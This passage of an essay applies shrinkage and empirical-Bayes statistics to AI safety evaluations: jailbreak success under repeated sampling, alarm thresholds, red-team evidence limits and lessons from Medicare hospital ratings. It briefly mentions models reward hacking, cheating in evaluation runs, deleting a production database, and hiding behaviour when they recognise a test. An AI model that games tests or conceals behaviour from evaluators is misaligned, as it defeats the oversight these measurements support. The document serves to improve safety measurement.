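The similar estimates don't show whether the model effects are fixed or random. GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, so an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 3.3 points. If the models' true accuracies had a standard deviation of 10 points, a random effect would reduce each model's distance from the average by about 10%. A model 10 points above the average would move by only one point, which is hard to see on a chart. If the effects are fixed, the narrower intervals come from assumptions about the questions.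 If they are random, some of the narrowing may come from the other 21 models, and the intervals would have the coverage problems described earlier for models far from the average.

The regression also separates variation between questions from variation across repeated attempts at the same question, which an average doesn't show. A set of models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks. Results on "Penguins in a Table", which asks about small tables of data, varied more between questions and less between attempts than results on "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are valid. In a safety test, the first pattern would mean that a few prompts reliably cause harm, and the second that many prompts occasionally do. A developer could fix the first problem by finding those prompts. The first pattern would also produce a larger design effect.

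### Prompts within one model

Variation between prompts matters especially when attempts are repeated. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the share of prompts that would produce at least one harmful response in N attempts, using far fewer attempts than N. Feng and colleagues fix the attack method, the AI model and the judge, and assume that each prompt has its own probability θ of success per attempt. They model θ as following a beta distribution across prompts and fit its parameters, a and b, to the success counts by maximum likelihood.

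A prompt with probability θ fails N times in a row with probability (1 − θ)ᴺ. Averaging this over the beta distribution and subtracting from 1 gives, for large N,

success rate after N attempts ≈ 1 − [Γ(a + b)/Γ(b)] × N⁻ᵃ,

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-integers. The parameter a controls how fast the risk grows. For example, with a = 0.4 and b = 4, the values in one of the paper's simulations, the success rate is 9% for a single attempt and about 89% after 1,000.

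The alternative of treating each prompt's raw rate as its true probability can underestimate risk, because a prompt with no successes in 100 attempts is assigned no chance of ever succeeding. A prompt with a true probability of 0.1% has a 90% chance of no successes in 100 attempts, but a 63% chance of at least one in 1,000. Feng and colleagues used 159 prompts, 100 attempts at each, and twelve combinations of attack, model and judge. Estimates from the raw rates differed from the true success rate after 1,000 attempts by 12.04 percentage points on average. A version of the beta method that also used the observed success rate after 100 attempts was off by 1.66 points.

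This shows that pooling can greatly improve a safety estimate, but each combination has its own beta distribution, so no information passes between AI models. Pooling across prompts also provides far more data for estimating the distribution than pooling across AI models. In the normal model, the estimate of 1 − s from five AI models falls between 0.51 and 3.8 times its true value in 80% of tables. With 159 prompts, the range is 0.87 to 1.16. The beta method's error rose only to 2.1 points with 80 prompts and 2.9 with 40.

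Some prompts may never succeed, for instance because a filter always blocks them. A beta distribution assigns zero probability to θ = 0, so its predicted success rate approaches 100% as N grows. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which a share π of prompts have θ = 0 and the rest follow the beta distribution. The predicted rate then levels off at 1 − π.

Estimating π is difficult because 100 failures look the same whether success is impossible or merely rare. With a = 0.4 and b = 4, about 26% of prompts produce no success in 100 attempts even though none is truly safe, and 60% of those produce one by the thousandth attempt. An evaluator who set π to 26% would predict that the success rate could never exceed 74%, but it reaches 89% after 1,000 attempts. The shape of the distribution near zero matters as much here as it did for GPT-6.2 Astra's low reward-hacking rate.

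*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) also fits beta mixtures to repeated tests of a single fixed system. It uses the mixtures to estimate other measures, including the probability that several attempts all succeed. It also applies them to prompt templates, treating each template as a question, to estimate how much the wording changes the results.

### A test of priors from other results

*Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation* (Ergun, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) comes closer to testing whether results from elsewhere improve an estimate. It describes an entry in a competition to predict whether an AI system would succeed on items from a new benchmark after seeing 0 to 31 of its outcomes. The entry used a beta prior with the weight of two tests. The prior's mean was the system's average success rate on other benchmarks if the system had results from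 at least two benchmark families, and the average over all systems otherwise.

They then tried other priors on 79 pairs of systems and benchmarks. The table gives the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. A perfect score is 0, and always predicting 50% scores 0.25.

| Prior mean | Weight in tests | Average score over all sample sizes | Score after 31 outcomes |
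|---|---|---|---|
| From other results | 0.5 | 0.208 | 0.1744 |
| From other results | 2 | 0.200 | 0.1742 |
| From other results | 8 | 0.209 | 0.1759 |
| From other results | 32 | 0.229 | 0.1919 |
| Always 50% | 2 | 0.200 | 0.1742 |

The prior built from millions of earlier responses did no better than a prior mean of 50%, and before any outcomes were observed it did slightly worse, with a score of 0.253. This is weaker evidence against the prior than it appears, because 46 of the 79 pairs used the average over all systems, which was close to 50%. Only the other 33 pairs could show a real difference. Ergun and colleagues had also tuned their method on these pairs, so the scores are not an independent test.

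Most of a Brier score is unavoidable, because even someone who knew the true success rate could not predict individual outcomes. Subtracting an estimate of that part suggests that, after 31 outcomes, a prior worth 32 tests gave a typical error of about 15 percentage points in the success rate, compared with 7 for a prior worth two tests. The same calculation gives a best weight of 2.0 tests, so the moment formula would have chosen almost exactly the weight that worked best. Heavy shrinkage did poorly here because success rates vary widely between benchmarks, which an empirical-Bayes analyst would have seen in the data.

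The study did not shrink several models' rates on one benchmark toward each other, which a safety table would require. None of the other studies compares such estimates with rates from much larger samples either. Evaluators with hundreds of runs per model could easily make this comparison. They could draw 20 runs for each model, shrink the resulting rates, and measure the error against the remaining runs, much as Efron and Morris checked early batting averages against the rest of the season.

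The benefit of shrinkage depends on how much the models differ, so one table would not settle the question. With 20 independent tests per model and a known between-model variance, shrinkage could remove about 91% of the expected squared error in AISI's cheating table, where the five rates are close together, but only about 9% in the table of nine reward-hacking rates. A fair test would need many tables that cover different harms and are chosen before anyone has seen how much their rates vary.

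## Average error and error on the most dangerous model

Such a test would still judge shrinkage by total squared error, which counts a five-point error the same whether it makes a safe model look slightly worse or a dangerous one look safer. Efron and Morris put distrust of this criterion first among the reasons statisticians had been slow to adopt Stein's method. The objection matters more in AI safety than in baseball, because a developer or regulator may use a harm rate to decide whether to release a model.

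### When shrinkage worsens one estimate

Suppose that a model's true rate lies a distance d from a known common value, that its raw rate has sampling variance V, and that the analyst keeps a fixed share s of the raw rate's distance. The expected squared error of the shrunken estimate is

s²V + (1 − s)²d².

The raw rate's expected squared error is V. Shrinkage therefore makes the estimate worse when (1 − s)²d² is greater than (1 − s²)V, which means

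d > √[(1 + s)/(1 − s)] × √V.

Fairall and Glinnan derive this condition for any s below 1. If s is the empirical-Bayes weight, the condition reduces to Zou and Liu's limit, so even the best s for a whole population of models can increase the error for one of them.

The table gives the limit for several values of s. The last two columns show the expected squared error after shrinkage divided by the expected squared error of the raw rate.

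| s | Limit, in standard errors | Error ratio at the common value | Error ratio four standard errors away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3 | 0.06 | 9.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.25 | 4.3 |
| 0.75 | 2.6 | 0.56 | 1.6 |
| 0.9 | 4.4 | 0.81 | 0.97 |

The loss is larger when the analyst has to estimate s. The textbook chapter *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* reports 1,000 simulations with ten true values, nine of them between −0.81 and 1.89 and the tenth at 4.00, all measured with a standard error of 1. Shrinking toward zero reduced the average squared error for each of the nine and cut the total from 10.12 to 8.13, but it raised the error for the tenth from 1.08 to 2.04. A constant factor of 0.75, about the average the formula would give here, would have produced an error of 1.6 for the tenth value. The rest of the increase arises because the formula shrinks the outlier more when chance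 has already lowered its result.

Outliers also reduce the total benefit of shrinkage, as *Adaptive and Robust Multi-Task Learning* (2022) points out. In the simulation, shrinkage cut the total error by 20%. Applied to the nine ordinary values alone, it would have cut their total error by about 37%.

### One dangerous model among six

Suppose an evaluator makes ten jailbreak attempts on each of six models. Every attempt fails on five of the models, and three attempts succeed on the sixth. The evaluator raises an alarm when a harm rate reaches 25%.

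The overall rate is 3 in 60, or 5%, so V is 0.05 × 0.95/10 and the standard error is 6.9 points. The squared deviations add up to 0.075, which gives χ² = 15.8 on 5 degrees of freedom. The moment estimate of s is (15.8 − 5)/15.8, or 0.68. Shrinking by this factor raises the other five models' rates from 0% to 1.6% and lowers the sixth model's rate from 30%, which is above the alarm line, to 22%, which is below it. The James–Stein factor is 0.81, which puts the sixth model at 25.25%, still above the line, so whether it triggers the alarm depends on which of these two standard formulas is used.

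If the other five models have no successes, the sixth model's raw rate reaches the line at three successes and its shrunken rate at four. The table gives the probability of an alarm for two possible true rates.

| Estimate compared with the 25% line | True rate 10% | True rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Raw rate | 7% | 62% |
| Shrunken rate | 1% | 35% |

With the common value fixed at 5% and s at 0.68, shrinkage lowers the root-mean-square error for a model with a true rate of 30% from 14.5 points to 12.7. With only ten attempts, the reduction in chance error outweighs the bias that shrinkage adds. Shrinkage lowers this error for any true rate between about 0.4% and 41%, but it also nearly halves the chance that the dangerous model sets off the alarm.

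The alarm line was meant for raw rates. For these values of s and the common value, a raw rate of 25% corresponds to a shrunken rate of 18.7%, so an evaluator could restore the original policy by moving the line to 18.7%. When all models have the same number of tests, shrinkage doesn't change their order, and the harm comes from shrinking the estimates without moving the alarm line.

### Unequal costs

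The right threshold depends on the costs of the two mistakes. Let L be the cost of missing a dangerous model divided by the cost of a false alarm, and let P be the probability that the true rate is above the line. Raising the alarm has an expected cost of 1 − P, and staying silent has an expected cost of P × L. The evaluator should therefore raise the alarm when

P > 1/(1 + L).

In the example, the beta-binomial model with s = 0.68 gives the sixth model's rate a Beta(3.2, 11.4) distribution. The mean is the shrunken rate of 22%, but there is a 35% probability that the true rate exceeds 25%. Raising the alarm is therefore justified if a miss is more than about 1.8 times as bad as a false alarm. This is true for most plausible weightings of the two errors, even though the estimate is below the 25% line. Comparing only the mean with the line is a mistake because it ignores the rest of the distribution.

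The alarm probabilities in the table lead to a similar answer. Compared with the shrunken rate, using the raw rate catches 27 more of every 100 models with a true rate of 30%, but raises about 6 more false alarms per 100 models with a true rate of 10%. If only one model in ten has the 30% rate, using the raw rate still gives a lower expected loss once L exceeds about 1.9.

The best single estimate can also change when underestimation and overestimation are not equally bad. Under squared error, the best estimate is the mean. If the loss is instead proportional to the size of the error, and each point of underestimation counts L times as much as a point of overestimation, the best estimate is the value that the true rate falls below with probability L/(1 + L). The table applies this rule to the two kinds of model in the example.

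| Cost of underestimation, L | Percentile to report | 3 successes in 10 | 0 successes in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50th | 21% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 75th | 29% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 91st | 37% | 5.3% |

With L = 3, the estimate for the sixth model is already close to its raw rate, and with L = 10 the estimate is well above that rate. An evaluator worried about underestimation therefore has no special reason to prefer the raw rate, which also doesn't account for the consequences of errors. These percentiles depend on the prior, though, and six models are too few to determine its shape well.

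### Limiting how far an estimate can move

Efron and Morris's limited-translation estimators, which gave a better prediction for Roberto Clemente in the baseball example, limit the bias for any one model. The analyst computes the shrunken estimate and uses it if it lies within D standard errors of the raw rate. Otherwise, the analyst moves the raw rate D standard errors toward the common value.

If a model is far from the rest, its estimate moves by the full D standard errors, so its expected squared error is about (1 + D²)V, however far away it is. Ordinary shrinkage allows larger errors. With 18 players, one player's expected squared error could reach 4.60 times that of the raw average. Efron and Morris calculated that a limit of 0.68 standard errors reduced this maximum to 1.52 times, but also gave up a fifth of the expected reduction in error.

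*Estimation in moderately misspecified models* (2026) studies the same trade-off for a single estimate with a known centre. One of its limited-translation rules moves the raw estimate by at most half a standard error, which keeps the expected squared error within 1.25 times that of the raw estimate. When the true value is at the centre, the rule's error is 0.42 times that of the raw estimate. A smoother rule with the same maximum error reaches only 0.63 at the centre, though such rules can do better over a wider range of true values.

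The limit makes the estimate more accurate for a truly exceptional case and less accurate for one that was merely unlucky. Thurman Munson's early average was 2.17 standard errors too low. Full shrinkage reduced the error to 1.08, while the 0.68 limit left it at 1.49. His error was the largest under every version, so the worst error on these data was larger with the limit than with full shrinkage, although in theory the limit lowers the worst expected error. Nobody could have told from the 45 at-bats alone that Clemente was exceptional and Munson unlucky.

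In a safety table, limiting the shrinkage risks a false alarm if a model's high raw rate was bad luck, while full shrinkage risks missing a model that really is dangerous. A safety analyst could therefore limit how far the formula lowers high rates but let it raise low rates in full. The estimates would then be too high on average, and the analyst would need to say so.

With the pooled standard error of 6.9 points, a limit of 0.68 standard errors would keep the estimate for the sixth model in the jailbreak example at 25.3%, just above the alarm line. But a model with a true rate of 30% has a standard error of 14.5 points with ten attempts. Using that standard error, the limit would allow a reduction of nearly 10 points and have no effect. For harm rates, the analyst has to choose the standard error as well as D, or set the limit directly in percentage points.

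### Finding the worst group in drug trials

Some recent evidence from medicine favours shrinkage even when the reader cares most about the worst case. Drug trials report the treatment's effect in subgroups of patients, and a doctor may worry about the subgroup in which the drug seems not to work. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (Wolbers, Pedrera Gómez and colleagues, 2026) simulated trials with 1,000 patients and 25 overlapping subgroups. It measured the effect as a hazard ratio, the rate of disease progression or death on the new treatment divided by the rate on the old one. In one scenario, the ratio was 1.00 (no benefit) in a subgroup containing 30% of the patients, 0.53 in two related subgroups, and 0.68 in all others.

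They ran 1,000 such trials and compared separate estimates for each subgroup with six versions of Bayesian shrinkage. In the table, errors are root mean square errors in the log hazard ratio.

| | No shrinkage | Shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in which the failing subgroup looked worst | 51% | 63–67% |
| Error for the failing subgroup | 0.20 | 0.22–0.31 |
| Coverage of its 95% interval | 95% | 73–93% |
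| Error for whichever subgroup looked worst | 0.40 | 0.23–0.27 |
| Coverage of its 95% interval | 81% | 89–93% |

Shrinkage identified the failing subgroup more often but made the drug look better there than it was. The average bias corresponds to an estimated hazard ratio between 0.79 and 0.91 when the true ratio was 1.00. However, shrinkage made the estimate for the worst-looking subgroup more accurate. Without shrinkage, the worst-looking subgroup was not the failing one in almost half the trials, usually because of chance, and its estimate was far too pessimistic.

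A reader of a safety table faces both problems. The reader can see which model looks worst but not which one is worst, and the raw rate for the worst-looking model tends to be too high. A company whose model ranks worst through bad luck can fairly complain. But the safety decision also depends on how bad the truly dangerous model looks, and in both the drug simulations and the jailbreak example, that model tends to look safer than it is.

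In a second simulation, with 500 patients and 15 subgroups, separate estimates identified the worst subgroup in 70% of trials. Shrinking each patient characteristic separately raised this to 77–79%, and shrinking all of them in one regression raised it to 89–90%. Much of the larger gain came from adjusting for the other patient characteristics. When Wolbers and colleagues added this adjustment to the separate analyses, those identified the worst subgroup in 87–89% of trials.

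Shrinkage may not be as helpful for identifying the worst AI model as it was for identifying the worst patient subgroup. It can change which group looks worst only by moving some estimates further than others. In the first simulation, subgroups contained between 15% and 80% of the patients, so the noisy estimates for small subgroups moved a long way. In AISI's cheating table, every model has the same number of runs, so no estimate can move further because it is based on fewer runs.

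If the models have different numbers of runs, shrinkage can make it harder to identify the most dangerous one. Suppose an established model cheats in 72 of 475 runs, or 15.2%, and a new model with a true rate of 30% gets only 20 runs. The new model's raw rate will be higher than the established model's 89% of the time. With the prior from the cheating table, which counts as 214 runs at 11%, the new model will have the higher shrunken rate only 11% of the time. This example is deliberately unfavourable to shrinkage, since the prior gives a 30% rate almost no probability. But a new model with few runs is also a likely place to find a rate outside the range of earlier models.

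The GALLIUM trial shows how shrinkage can reverse the apparent direction of an effect. It compared two antibody treatments, each given with chemotherapy, in 1,202 patients with follicular lymphoma. Among low-risk patients, 40 of whom died or had their disease progress, the hazard ratio was 1.17 (95% interval 0.63 to 2.19), which suggests that the new treatment did harm. The six shrunken estimates ranged from 0.68 to 0.89, all suggesting a benefit. The overall ratio was 0.66, so benefit may well be the better guess, but nearly all the support for it comes from patients outside the subgroup.

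### What a clean result can prove about rare harms

For rare harms, the problem is usually too little evidence rather than a high rate that shrinkage might hide. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates an evidential ceiling, the largest factor by which a single result can shift the odds between elevated and acceptable risk, given the testing budget. On a fixed set of prompts, the most reassuring result is one with no harmful responses, so the ceiling on reassurance is the factor by which that result shifts the odds toward acceptable risk.

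Let the elevated harm rate be p and the acceptable rate be half of it. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is the probability of no harmful responses at the elevated rate divided by the probability at the acceptable rate:

[(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]ⁿ.

Multiplying the prior odds of elevated risk by this ratio gives the odds after the test, so a ratio near 1 leaves the odds almost unchanged. The table uses 520 prompts, the size of the jailbreak benchmark AdvBench, and treats the prompts as independent.

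| Elevated rate | Chance that a model at this rate gets a clean result | Likelihood ratio of a clean result | Likelihood ratio of one harmful response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 0.97 | 1.95 |

If the elevated harm rate is 1%, a clean result (520 harmless responses) is strong evidence for the lower rate. Even a result with one harmful response favours the lower rate, because about five would be expected at the elevated rate. If the elevated rate is 0.1%, a clean result lowers the probability of elevated risk only from 50% to 43%, and a model with that rate would pass 59.4% of the time. A clean result and a single harmful response are equally informative when the elevated rate is 0.133%. Below that rate, the single harmful response is stronger evidence.

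Kaur's choice of a halved rate affects these figures but not the main conclusion. If the alternative were a model that never caused harm, the likelihood ratio at 0.1% would still be 0.59. Without any assumption about alternatives, zero harmful responses in 520 gives a one-sided 95% upper limit of 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. That limit is far too high to be useful for a harm that matters at a rate of 1 in 10,000.

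Kaur sets the required strength of evidence by comparing how bad the two errors are, as the alarm rule does. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the prior odds are even, the likelihood ratio must be 0.01 or less. A clean result then needs 915 prompts for an elevated rate of 1%, 9,204 for 0.1% and 92,097 for 0.01%. Related prompts raise these numbers because a model is more likely to pass all of them.

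Shrinkage can make up for the shortage only to the extent that the models are alike. If six models each have a clean result on 520 prompts, pooling them gives zero harmful responses in 3,120 and an upper limit of about 0.1%, but that limit applies to the sixth model only if it has the same harm rate as the others. If the analyst trusts exchangeability to some degree, the other models' results can change the prior odds for the sixth to that degree, but the likelihood ratio from its own test remains 0.77 for an elevated rate of 0.1%.

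A handful of other models can't change the prior odds very much either. Suppose we knew that five models had acceptable rates, and started with a uniform prior on the share of all models that do. The probability that an untested sixth model has an elevated rate would be 1 in 7, or about 14%. Its own clean result on 520 prompts lowers this to 11%. We would need to know that 99 exchangeable models had acceptable rates to bring the probability down to the roughly 1% that a cost ratio of 100 requires without testing the new model.

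Empirical Bayes can hide this limit by using a confident prior. In the six-model jailbreak example, the probability that a model with no successes in ten attempts has a true rate above 25% is 4.2% with a uniform prior and 0.13% with the prior estimated from the table. If missing a dangerous model is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the alarm threshold is about 1%, so the model fails with the uniform prior and passes with the estimated one. The ten attempts are the same in both cases, so the extra reassurance comes from the other five models and the assumed shape of the beta distribution.

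A test that better separates unsafe models from acceptable ones can provide useful evidence without thousands of prompts. In Kaur's illustrative example, an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. Each campaign counts as one trial, however many messages it contains. One failed campaign is then as informative as a clean result on about 4,400 prompts at a rate of 0.1%. A campaign that succeeds against 90% of both kinds provides no evidence about which kind a model is.

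To learn how well a campaign detects unsafe models, evaluators have to try it on a model known to have the dangerous capability. They also need to know how often it succeeds against acceptable models. Using these reference models as evidence about the test assumes that the new model will respond to the campaign as they did, but not that its harm rate resembles theirs. The assumption fails if the new model recognises the test and hides its behaviour.

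### Scoring estimates of rare events

Comparing estimation methods for rare harms requires a score that works for very small probabilities. Squared error barely penalizes an estimate of zero when the true rate is 1 in 10,000, while common scores based on relative error become infinite when the estimate is zero.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a score that handles both cases. For a true probability q and an estimate p, the loss is the integral

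∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = q to t = p.

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when p is zero. The exponent α sets the weight given to underestimates relative to overestimates. When α is 1.5 and ε is negligible, an estimate ten times too low has the same loss as one ten times too high. When α is 2, the low estimate's loss is 4.8 times as large. Each loss is multiplied by q^(α − 2) so that the same relative error counts about equally however rare the harm is.

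Parulekar and Liu tested the score on three small language models with one, two and four layers. The task was to estimate how often a random input would make a model choose a particular token (a word or part of one) as its next output. They ran about 4.3 billion random inputs to find the true probabilities, which ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. Methods that searched for triggering inputs often found none and returned zero. QLD, an older method that works on the model's internal activations, usually gave estimates that were too high. Parulekar and Liu's own method had less bias, but its errors varied more from token to token.

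The ranking of the methods depended on the penalties for error. With α = 1.5, the new method had the lowest loss on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. With α = 2, QLD did better because its overestimates avoided the heaviest penalties. Parulekar and Liu conclude that the method that overestimates may be preferable in an audit for catastrophic risk. The experiments covered single tokens in tiny models, so they provide little evidence about which method would work best for harmful behaviour in a large model.

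Unlike the proportional costs considered earlier, this loss has its lowest expected value when the estimate is the mean of the analyst's distribution, whatever the value of α, because Parulekar and Liu designed it to reward honest estimates. For the sixth jailbroken model, that mean is still 22%. The score can help an analyst choose between flawed methods, but it gives no reason to add a safety margin. An analyst who wants one has to put it in the decision rule or report a higher percentile.

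A score based on relative error can even favour shrinkage. Suppose the true harm rates in the jailbreak example are 30% for the sixth model and 1% for each of the others. With α = 2 and a negligible ε, lowering the sixth model's estimate from 30% to 22% adds 0.05 to the loss, and raising each of the others from 0% to 1.6% leaves a loss of 0.09 instead of an enormous one. Counting missed harmful responses favours the raw rates instead. Over 10,000 attempts on each model, the raw rates would miss 100 harmful responses from each of the five safer models, or 500 in total, while the shrunken rates would miss about 790 from the sixth model alone.

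## Publishing raw and shrunken rates

Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, had to choose between raw and shrunken rates long before AI evaluators did. It chose to publish shrunken rates on its website Hospital Compare, which gave each hospital's death rate for heart attacks and other conditions. Statisticians argued about that choice for years. The statisticians had thousands of hospitals to study and could check the estimates against later deaths.

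### Why small hospitals looked average

About 15% of Medicare patients who reach a hospital alive after a heart attack die within 30 days. George, Ročková and colleagues (2015), in *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting*, analysed 377,615 Medicare heart attack cases at 4,289 hospitals. Each hospital had between 1 and 2,782 patients, with a median of 79, so many raw death rates were very noisy.

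Medicare used a logistic regression with a random effect for each hospital:

log[p/(1 − p)] = αₕ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ, with αₕ ~ Normal(μ, σ²).

Here p is a patient's probability of dying, the x's describe the patient on arrival (age, earlier heart attacks and so on), and αₕ is the effect of hospital h. All the hospital effects come from one normal distribution, so the regression shrinks them toward μ, and it shrinks those with the fewest patients most. Medicare then published

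(predicted deaths / expected deaths) × national death rate.

The predicted deaths use the hospital's own shrunken effect, and the expected deaths use μ for the same patients. The ratio of predicted to expected deaths is meant to avoid penalising a hospital for treating sicker people.

Suppose that hospital effects have a standard deviation of 0.2 in log-odds and that two hospitals treat average patients. At one, 6 of 20 patients die, and at the other, 600 of 2,000 die, so both have a raw rate of 30%. The shrunken rate is about 16% for the first hospital and about 29% for the second.

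This is sensible if small hospitals are no better or worse than large ones, but there was good evidence that they were worse. Ross, Normand and Wang (2010), in *Hospital Volume and 30-Day Mortality for Three Common Medical Conditions*, studied about 3.5 million hospital stays and found lower mortality at hospitals that treated more patients for heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. Silber, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2010), in *The Hospital Compare Mortality Model and the Volume–Outcome Relationship*, tested Medicare's method on claims for 208,157 heart attack patients at 3,629 hospitals, comparing the shrunken results with those of an ordinary logistic regression. They concluded that Medicare's model underestimated how much worse low-volume hospitals typically performed, and that it should probably include volume.

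### The statisticians' defence

Medicare's administrators asked an umbrella committee of statistical societies for advice. Six statisticians, Ash, Fienberg and colleagues (2012), responded with the white paper *Statistical Issues in Assessing Hospital Performance*. Their funding came through a Yale centre that also wrote the measure's specifications, and one of the six, Sharon-Lise Normand, had co-written the 2006 paper that proposed the model. The centre did not comment on their findings.

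Ash and colleagues defended shrinkage itself against critics who complained that it hid differences between hospitals. They argued that a large reduction in reported variation is appropriate when the true differences are small. Critics also wanted to leave small hospitals out of the calculation, since their estimates would end up near the national average anyway. Ash and colleagues answered that these hospitals still provide useful data on how patients' conditions affect their risk.

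They accepted much of the criticism of the common target, however. They gave top priority to evaluating targets that depend on a hospital's characteristics, so that a small rural hospital's rate might move toward the rate of other small rural hospitals. But they were cautious about using the number of patients a hospital treats for the condition. Practice may improve care, but good results may also attract patients, and a low number may be a sign that the model has not fully adjusted for how sick the patients are. They suggested using patient numbers from an earlier period and giving priority to other characteristics.

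They also insisted that these characteristics should affect only the estimate for a hospital, not the standard for judging it. If small hospitals had their own standard, a small hospital with a high death rate could count as normal for its size. Similarly, a developer's record may be useful evidence about its next model's harm rate, but it is no reason to allow that model a higher rate.

### Targets that depend on size

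George and colleagues fitted Medicare's model to two years of data, along with several alternatives in which μ depends on the hospital. In the simplest alternative, μ is a linear function of the logarithm of volume, with an estimated slope of −0.106 (95% interval −0.116 to −0.096). With that slope, the same patient would have about 27% lower odds of dying at a hospital with 467 heart attack patients over three years than at one with 23.

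George and colleagues then checked the predictions on the next six months of data. A hospital with three patients provides almost no evidence on whether its own prediction was right, but all the small hospitals together provide a good test. They matched each of the 1,302 patients at the 747 lowest-volume hospitals to five similar patients at the 753 highest-volume hospitals.

| | Small hospitals | Matched patients at large hospitals |
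|---|---|---|
| Observed death rate | 28.3% | 19.8% |
| Predicted by Medicare's model | 23.1% | 21.6% |
| Predicted with a target based on volume | 28.4% | 20.7% |
| Predicted with volume, staffing and cardiac procedures | 29.6% | 21.0% |

Medicare's model predicted a gap of 1.5 percentage points, but the actual gap was 8.5. Matching can't rule out differences that the claims data don't record, but that matters less here because this test only compares the predictions with actual deaths. The association also persisted when George and colleagues replaced volume with the number of beds in 2008, before the study period. This partly addresses the white paper's concern about cause and effect.

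The two approaches also led to very different labels. George and colleagues called a hospital's mortality high if its 95% interval lay entirely above the national average. Under Medicare's model, 30 of 4,396 hospitals met this condition, none of them among the 1,116 in the lowest quarter by volume. Under the most detailed model, 1,028 did, including 906 in the lowest quarter. Among the largest hospitals, the number fell from 20 under Medicare's model to 4 under the most detailed one.

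The new model is clearly better for a patient choosing between a small and a large hospital. It is less fair to a good small hospital, because almost all the evidence for its label may come from other hospitals of its size. George and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They recommend publishing the uncertainty and looking for characteristics that distinguish good small hospitals from bad ones.

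### What carries over to AI models

Medicare's shrinkage hid a known difference between hospitals, and shrinkage can do the same for AI models that are not exchangeable. Testing hospitals in groups revealed the problem, and AI evaluators can test models the same way. Suppose they shrink the rates of new models toward 11%, but new models really misbehave in 20% of runs. One model with 4 harmful outcomes in 20 runs would not prove the target wrong, since a model with a true rate of 11% would have 4 or more in 17% of 20-run evaluations. Ten new models with 40 harmful outcomes in 200 runs would be about four standard errors above the expected 22. An evaluator could therefore learn that the target is wrong for new models in general long before having enough data on any one of them. But the evaluator would need results from ten new models, while Medicare had hundreds of small hospitals from the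 start.

Hospitals treat different patients, so Medicare needed a regression to make their death rates comparable. AI evaluators can instead give every model the same tasks. They can also run more tests to measure a model's harm rate, whereas Medicare could not increase the number of heart attack patients at a small hospital to measure its death rate.

A developer that tests its own model can also choose a small sample, knowing that shrinkage will then pull the result close to the average. Medicare had less of this problem because a small hospital has little control over how many patients it gets.

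A comparison with peers may also leave the reader's question unanswered. Ash and colleagues give the example of one hospital with mostly low-risk patients and an expected death rate of 6%, and another with very sick patients and an expected rate of 16%. If both perform as expected, they get the same score, so a particular patient can't use the score to choose between them. Similarly, an AI model may be no worse than its competitors and still be too dangerous to release.

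### How AI results appear now

Published AI results differ in how much a reader can check. Anthropic's account of the Mythos 5 incident gives a count, 9 of 43 runs, from which anyone can calculate an interval. Irregular also gave counts for its cyber challenges. AISI's text on cheating gives no confidence intervals, and readers have to work out the counts for most of the models it covers from press reports.

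A percentage alone doesn't show how uncertain the estimate is. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests. Both 43 refusals in 47 requests and 1,830 in 2,000 would give that rate. The 95% Wilson interval for the share of requests not refused would be 3.4% to 19.9% in the smaller sample and 7.4% to 9.8% in the larger one.

Gray Swan's tracker is one of the more informative public sources. Its front page shows single percentages, but it briefly defines each measure, such as the chance of a break within one attempt, and offers the data behind its charts for download. The page for the reward-hacking benchmark also gave the interval for Opus 5.5 used earlier. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers cannot train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking whether the tasks and scoring are reasonable.

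The tracker would also need a separate shrinkage calculation for each measure, because the set of models varies from one measure to another. For example, a public contest in November covered 24 models. Their break rates per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

The HiveTrace leaderboard ranks guardrail classifiers, which screen messages for unsafe content, by their average rates of false alarms and missed threats. HiveTrace publishes no sample sizes or confidence intervals and warns that small differences in rank may not be statistically significant.

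### What the 2026 guidance asks for

In January 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, released a draft of voluntary practices, NIST AI 800-2, for public comment. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers three stages: defining the objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results.

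Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the draft's reporting practices. Under the draft, evaluators should analyse statistical uncertainty, including variation between repeated answers and from the choice of test items, and recognise that prompt formats and test environments can add variation that the analysis misses. The draft advises them to "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results" and to qualify their claims properly. It treats the release of transcripts as an emerging practice.

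If AISI published item-level results for its cheating study, readers could calculate the sampling variance, and with it the shrinkage factor, instead of guessing how strongly repeated runs are correlated.

The Princeton researchers want NIST to go further. They tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs per task, and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. They ask evaluators to report how results vary between runs of the same task, the worst outcomes, and the severity of failures. Severity matters when comparing harm rates because a model that deletes a production database in 5% of runs is more dangerous than one that leaves a file in the wrong format equally often.

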